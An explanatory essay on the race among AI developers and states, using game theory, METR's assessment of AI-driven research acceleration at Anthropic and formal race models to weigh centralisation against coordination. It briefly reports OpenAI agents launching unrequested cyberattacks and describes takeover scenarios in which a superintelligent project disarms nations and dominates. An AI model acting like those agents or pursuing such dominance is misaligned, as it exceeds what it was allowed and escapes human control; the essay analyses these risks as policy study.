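# The race between states and companies to build advanced AI, and whether centralising development would end it

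## What the AI race is and what centralisation would mean

The AI race is the contest among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. The main contestants are frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The contest is a race because each developer's speed depends on its fear that another will get there first.

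Several of the people who run these companies now think the field is moving too fast. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The second was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had launched cyberattacks that summer on targets nobody had asked them to attack. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

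None of the four promised that day to slow down alone. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on speed to agreement across the industry and between governments. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers had described the same dilemma in July, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go first, without waiting for government, or admit to "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they bind.

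### Who is racing, and for what

The American contest at the frontier is mostly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026). Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX, also build their own models, and Berkowitz puts xAI in a top four. China has a wider field of developers, and some of them have unusual origins. Gul lists DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI, along with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax. Newcomers can appear quickly. Xiaomi, a maker of consumer goods, joined in 2025, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, followed in June 2026 with a model that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Not all of these companies are frontier developers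 in the strict sense, since some are strong in only one category, as ByteDance is in video.

These developers are in three contests at once. In the commercial one, they compete for customers and investors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman has delayed OpenAI's listing on safety grounds. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the stock market strongly discourages restraint, even where executives sincerely want it. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay.

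The contest between states is about security. The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that the United States and China keep racing while voicing worries about the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Companies also compete for the support of their own governments. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, described the rise of "patriotic tech", with Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all seeking contracts with the US Department of Defense or allied ministries and presenting their work as serving national goals. Bego expects such ties to deepen distrust between countries. She also thinks they could keep spending high for longer than investors alone would tolerate,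 because a government that regards AI as strategic has a reason to prop up the market. The three contests therefore reinforce one another, and a remedy for one can fail to end the others.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*), approaching the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence each year. The figure for the first four companies alone is more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). These totals cover data centres, chips and everything else the companies build, so they overstate what goes into training frontier models. Still, four of the five firms spent more on such investments in the third quarter than their operations brought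 in.

How far ahead the United States is depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months and American computing capacity at about seven times China's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a similar ratio in *The Epoch Brief*, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 having gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported a much smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), of about 3% in performance, the lowest on record. These figures need not conflict, because a small difference in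 performance today can still take the follower months to close.

Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, and that beyond that point the rival pulls ahead. He also wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. If his argument and Epoch AI's seven-month average are both right, a slowdown confined to American companies would use up the lead before that work was done, and getting the rest of the time would require China to slow down too.

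### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this bind. In each, developers A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
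| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2 each, though both would get 3 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in this game, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

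Now suppose that each developer would rather see both go carefully than win alone, perhaps because it believes that the winner of a hurried race might lose control of what it had built. The top two payoffs change places, and the result is the assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Holding back is now A's best reply if B holds back, and racing is its best reply if B races. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If the numbers are treated as amounts, and *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back brings A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. So two developers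 that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each thinks the other will probably race.

The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing. Racing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will hold back. The remedy therefore depends on the game. In an assurance game, good information may be enough, because neither developer has a reason to race if each can see that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is still the better choice with that information, so somebody has to alter the payoffs. A government could, for instance, impose a penalty worth 2 on any developer that races. Racing would then bring 2 against a rival that holds back and 0 against one that races, while holding back would still bring 3 and 1.

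Commentators usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma, as Martin did and as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But Martin explained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not exploit it, which, taken at face value, describes an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would accept the assurance and race anyway, which is roughly what Sacks suspects. Public statements cannot show which game the companies are in, because a company in either has reason to say that it would slow down if others did. The pull of the stock market suggests a prisoner's dilemma, while fear of losing control of AI suggests an assurance game.

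The players may not share the same payoffs. One developer with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs is enough to prevent cooperation in an assurance game. It will race whatever the other does, and the other, expecting this, does better to race too. Berkowitz noted that no one in China had a similar public change of heart in September. If Chinese developers or their government prefer winning alone, American sincerity will not produce mutual restraint.

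### Three remedies and four causes

Centralisation means placing advanced AI development under one authority. A single national project would do this within one country by replacing or absorbing its competing frontier developers. A government that only buys from several developers, as the US Department of Defense does, has not centralised development. Several states would own and govern a joint international project together. It could replace their existing developers, or it could run alongside them, in which case the existing race could continue.

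Under coordination, developers stay separate but agree on limits or standards. Amodei, for example, proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and then seeking terms with authoritarian governments. He calls this pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability, but not halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

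Each remedy might act on one or more of four causes of the race, and the payoff tables help show how. One cause is the number of rivals. Suppose one racing developer is enough to make restraint a losing choice, and A is 90% sure that each rival will hold back, independently of the others. With one rival, A is confident enough to hold back too. But each of the seven American companies on Gul's list has six domestic rivals, and the chance that all six hold back is 0.9^6, or about 0.53, barely above the threshold of one half in the assurance game. With one Chinese developer added, the chance falls below the threshold, to 0.48. A single national project would reduce the seven American companies to one but wouldn't reduce the number of Chinese developers. A joint project could go further if China joined and brought in its many developers. Coordination doesn't remove any rivals, so it has to raise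 confidence in each one instead.

Another cause is the prize, meaning whatever a developer expects to gain by winning, whether money, military strength or political control. A larger prize makes it more tempting to race when a rival holds back, which pushes an assurance game towards a prisoner's dilemma. Merging companies into a national project could remove the lure of share prices and stock listings, but the military prize would remain, and one government would hold it. States in a joint project could agree in advance to divide the gains. Separate developers could shrink the prize by agreeing not to build the most powerful systems, if they could trust one another to comply.

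Enmity is how much worse a developer considers a rival's safe win than its own. It lowers the payoff for being left behind. If that payoff falls from 1 to −4 in the assurance game, A must be more than 86% sure that B will hold back before holding back makes sense, up from 50%. A national project could end feuds between American companies without changing how Washington regards Beijing. A joint project is more promising for reducing enmity between states because each member would own part of the winner.

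The last cause is ignorance of what others are doing, which alone can keep two developers racing even when both are willing to slow down. People inside one project can see one another's work. Evaluators placed inside separate companies could give rivals some of the same knowledge, if both sides trust them. A national project would do little to inform anyone abroad, and if the government classified the research, foreign rivals would know less than they do now, when companies publish results and sell their models.

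## Why developers and governments believe the winner gains power

The prize depends more on a prediction than the other three causes of the race do. Many people who build AI expect a small lead to grow until nobody can close it. They reason that once AI systems are good enough to do AI research, the developer with the best systems will improve them faster than its rivals can improve theirs. Eventually its systems would far exceed human ability at almost everything, a level that researchers call superintelligence. The developer, or the government that controls it, would then use them to gain economic, military or political power that no rival could resist.

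In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought that one project's chance of gaining it depended largely on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that took days or weeks, the front-runner would probably complete the transition before any other project began it. If it took decades, several projects could go through the transition at the same time. If it took months or a few years, either outcome was possible.

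Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could in effect become a world government. The project must decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board might command systems able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then share power only if it chose to. Forethought calls this list of capabilities speculative, and also allows for a future in which competitors soon catch up and governments adapt to AGI without much trouble.

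In Forethought's account, the danger that the winner will dominate depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, how much of it the project can manage without outside suppliers, and who wins. A private company is the least likely to dominate, because its government has far more force, can watch the company and can seize it. A government project faces no such check at home, and the people controlling it could misuse their power there. Other countries might still restrain it by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until it gave them access to the model. Because a government could take over the winning company, foreign states have reason to fear even a race that appears commercial.

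### How a six-month lead could grow

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, with the gap measured in months of progress at the normal speed of research. A's systems now become good enough to speed up its research. B, still working at normal speed, needs six months to reach the same point. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Speed of A's research | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months if B speeds up equally at month 6 | Gap after 12 months if B never speeds up |
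|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice normal | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Ten times normal | 60 | 60 | 114 |

At normal speed, B stays six months behind A. If both speed up tenfold, B is still six calendar months behind, but A makes five years' worth of progress in that time. If only A speeds up, perhaps because B lacks the computing power, the gap grows to nine and a half years' worth of progress after one year.

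The example assumes that A's speed stays constant, which is unlikely. Better systems might speed up A's research further and widen the gap. But discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and A would face this first because it is ahead. The example also assumes that B learns nothing from A.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Developers have published some evidence that AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make training code run. The speedup rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported.

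The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees to the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

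METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with a clear definition of success, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4.

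METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

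Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution for a company in a race, but it means rivals and governments have to guess how far ahead Anthropic is.

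Anthropic's public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa wrote that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

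Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raised this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12.

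By the same calculation, labour would have to speed up more than a hundredfold for progress to reach ten times its normal speed. METR's estimate puts Anthropic near the middle row of the table, and the bottom row is much further away than it looks. Whether Anthropic could reach the bottom row soon depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

Some forecasters think it could. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, AI researchers will become so good in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The earlier miss is a reason to take METR's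 evidence seriously, but also to avoid relying too heavily on the next forecast.

Progress looks slower where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results on publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the AI designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Choosing what to study is also hard to check, and a leader whose AI does it poorly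 still has to wait for people to choose.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its assessment cannot show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers. If every developer speeds up equally, their order and the number of months between them stay the same, although each month of lead represents more progress.

### The money

The commercial rewards are already large without superintelligence. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which put OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten. Companies can also spend this revenue on computing power, which helps them build the next model.

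Investors have paid prices that assume much more of this growth, so they need it to continue. Anthropic planned to list at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars and has now gone public, in what Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, called a blockbuster offering.

Even a growing developer has to keep releasing better models if it wants to charge high prices, because customers can soon buy the performance of its best model cheaply elsewhere. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Developers therefore have a reason to move fast even if none of them ever dominates. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been growing very fast at the same time, which does not fit well with the idea of a single winner.

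### Why a lead may not last

The leading developers are close together, and which one is ahead depends on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the Epoch Capabilities Index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the overall index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1 at 166. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by 11 November.

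The gap between the US and China has narrowed too. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*).

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the model files so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model scores about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models can still do damage despite this lag. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues described, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A leader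 that relied on superior hacking would therefore have an advantage of months, perhaps only a few, over the rest of the world.

A follower can also steal the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and might even get the model itself. In the example above, if B could always copy what A had two months earlier, it would never be more than two months behind. But at ten times normal speed, A would make 20 months' worth of progress in those two months. B would also need chips to run a stolen model. Stewart noted that trade data suggest smugglers have moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. But China still has far less computing capacity than the United States and could run far fewer copies of the same model.

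Public scores may also understate the leader's advantage, because a developer can use a model internally before outsiders know about it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but argued that this account is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Close public scores are therefore good evidence against a large lead among released models, but weaker evidence about unreleased ones.

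Even a real technical lead brings power only if it changes something outside the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based their argument on this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. They restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers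 that frontier AI agents wrote.

Slow adoption makes it unlikely that the leader in AI would suddenly dominate the whole economy. Even with five years' worth of extra progress, the leader would still need factories, permits and willing customers, and rivals could respond while it obtained them. Slow adoption offers less protection against sabotage or hacking, because an attacker does not need its target to adopt anything, and against a government that can order its own army to use a new system.

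### Why the belief matters even if it is false

A developer may race even if it thinks the winner is unlikely to dominate. In the earlier assurance game, A gets 1 if it is left behind and must be more than 50% sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose A now believes there is a 5% chance that B's lead would bring domination, which A values at −99. A's average payoff for being left behind falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−99), or −4. This raises the confidence it needs in B to about 86%, just as strong enmity did. A would behave the same way even if the true chance of domination were zero, as the United States did when it built missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

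A developer that doubts the winner would gain lasting power may still race if it thinks a rival believes in that prize and will race for it. Two developers could even end up racing when both doubt that a lead would last, because each suspects the other of believing it would.

Racing can also make the belief more accurate. Developers and governments that fear falling behind spend more on research and computing power, which speeds up AI progress, and faster progress makes each month of lead a bigger advantage. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads. Other developers can apply the same reasoning to Anthropic.

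Telling developers that the prize is exaggerated will therefore not help much unless each also knows that its rivals are convinced. Making it safer to come second could do more. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence. If stronger defences cut A's estimate of the chance of domination from 5% to 1%, its average payoff for being left behind would rise from −4 to 0, and it would need to be only 67% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself.

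## How rivalry lowers the safety each developer chooses

In the payoff tables, each developer could only hold back or race, but most real decisions are matters of degree. A developer must decide how many weeks to spend testing a new model, how many researchers to put on safety and how much computing power to divert from making the model more capable. Each precaution can delay the developer, and one that expects the winner to gain lasting power will be reluctant to accept the delay.

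In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much safety a rational developer would give up to finish sooner. Much of the later mathematical work on AI races is an extension or critique of their report.

### The 2013 model

Suppose *n* developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources and is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. Each developer then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first and wins.

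The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every developer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it), and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A developer doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, which would describe developers that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

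The number *μ* measures how much capability matters relative to skipping safety precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score. If *μ* is 1, this lets the weakest possible developer tie with the strongest possible developer that takes full precautions. If *μ* is 10, abandoning precautions has much less effect on who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues first considered developers that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Because nothing the developers know distinguishes them from one another, in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* developers wins with probability 1/*n*.

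To find that *s*, suppose one developer cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its score rises by *ε*, so it beats a rival that would have finished less than *ε* ahead. Because every capability from 0 to *μ* is equally likely, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. A safe win is worth *e* more to the developer than a rival's safe win, and a win is safe with probability *s*, so each win it takes from a rival is worth *es*. The cut therefore has an expected gain of *ε* × *es*/*μ*.

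The cut also has a cost. The developer would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Developers go on cutting for as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and stop when the two are equal:

*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s*\* = *μ*/(*ne*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the complete formula is *s*\* = min(1, *μ*/(*ne*)). This matches the formula in the 2013 report. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*\*.

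When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two developers each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five developers, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Suppose there are two developers, A and B. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and receive 0.5 on average. But A could lower its safety to 0.9, which would raise its chance of winning to 59.5% and its average payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. B has the same reason to cut its safety, and each keeps responding to the other until both reach 0.5, where each receives 0.25 and neither gains by cutting further. If A went down to 0.4 while B stayed at 0.5, A would again win 59.5% of the time but receive only 0.24. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers end up worse off, with half of what complete safety would have given them, even though neither has made a mistake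 or misjudged the risk.

In the formula, halving enmity raises safety as much as halving the number of developers. At an enmity of 0.5, two developers choose complete safety and five choose 0.4. Each extra developer lowers safety by less than the one before. At an enmity of 1, going from two developers to three lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.33, while going from five to six lowers it from 0.2 to 0.17. A merger that leaves several developers in the race therefore raises safety less than one that leaves only two.

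### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Developers today know a good deal about their own capability. Anthropic, for instance, measures how fast its own research is going. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for developers that know their own capability but not their rivals'. A developer with capability *x* then chooses

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak developers take the biggest risks because they would seldom win anyway and so lose little by making their rare wins less safe. With two developers and *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The strongest possible developer chooses 0.5, as it did when it knew nothing about capabilities, and every other developer chooses less, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

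If all developers know each other's capability, the danger depends on the gap between the top two. Suppose A leads B by Δ and chooses safety *s*. B could overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and would then receive about *s* − Δ. If B lets A win, it receives (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The two amounts are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety A can choose without tempting B to overtake. The smaller A's lead, the lower this limit. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.5 allows A a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90%.

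The following table gives the chance of disaster with two developers, worked out from the formulas in the 2013 report.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest in every row when developers know nobody's capability, including their own. If they do know their own, it is less clear whether they should also know their rivals'. When each developer knows only its own capability, a very risky win requires a weak winner, which happens only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, a risky win requires only that the top two developers be close, which is more common when *μ* is large. Public knowledge is therefore worse when enmity is 1 and *μ* is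 2 or 4. It is better at an enmity of 0.5, because a developer that can see it is well behind has little reason to take risks, and the leader has room to be careful.

When each developer knows only its own capability, adding developers can lower the danger instead of raising it. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two developers but 1.3% with five, since a weak developer is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that merging teams was usually the better way to reduce danger. They also warned that secrecy, which might help in some races, makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

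These results depend on the highest score always winning. Research involves more luck than that, so in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker of two states win some of the time. They used "decisiveness", written *m*, to measure how much a small advantage matters. A state whose capability minus safety is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50. When *m* is low, cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning so little that neither state does much of it.

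Greater decisiveness usually made the race more dangerous, and it also determined whether openness helped. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and *μ* of 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge was safer because states that learned they were far behind stopped taking risks. The 2013 warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races in which a small advantage almost settles the result, and many AI developers believe they are in such a race.

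Emery-Xu and colleagues used the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States had begun to hide its findings. It was soon spending heavily, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war and feared a German bomb, so this example cannot separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity.

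Their other cases show that information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. Better information might have prevented the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, since the Soviet Union turned out in 1961 to have four missiles to America's 40. But the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 made the American government speed up a satellite programme it had given low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it predicts what states will do.

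The effect of information also depends on what it is about. Each developer in the 2013 model chooses its safety once, so it cannot respond to a rival's later actions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep developing until they decide to stop, and that can find out whether the other has stopped. If that news arrives quickly, a firm can stop and expect its rival to follow. If it arrives too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. A developer may cut corners if it learns that its rival is close, but it may stop if it learns that its rival has stopped. Inspectors who report on conduct could therefore be useful even in a race where publishing capability scores would be harmful.

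### Short races and long ones

In the models so far, developers calculate their best choice. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that players tend to copy whatever has worked for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used it to study a race of *W* steps for a large prize *B*. A safe developer pays for precautions at each step and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and moves *v* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers also earn small rewards along the way, and an unsafe developer that is caught can lose its reward for a step.

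In a short race the prize matters far more than anything else. Two safe developers share it after *W* steps, so each earns *B*/2*W* per step. Two unsafe developers finish *v* times sooner, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of (1 − *p*)*vB*/2*W*. Both are better off being safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, for an average of (1 − *p*)*vB*/*W*, and leaves the safe one with nothing. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Averaging over both kinds of rival, safety pays only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

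*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

Han and colleagues showed that this stricter condition decides which behaviour spreads by imitation. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the chance of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Below 33%, they earn more on average by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues concluded that forcing them to be safe would hold back useful innovation.

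That conclusion depends on who suffers from a setback. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' average payoff, and found nearly the same thresholds when a setback also harmed the other developers. Their measure leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. Faster progress might justify a 30% chance that a company loses its investment, but it would not justify the same chance of a public catastrophe.

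In a long race, the small rewards at each step add up to more than the final prize. If unsafe development is likely enough to cause setbacks or be detected, developers do better by staying safe, or by starting safely and then copying their rival's last move. Copying works because there is time to penalise a rival for cutting corners. In a short race, the rival may win before anyone can respond.

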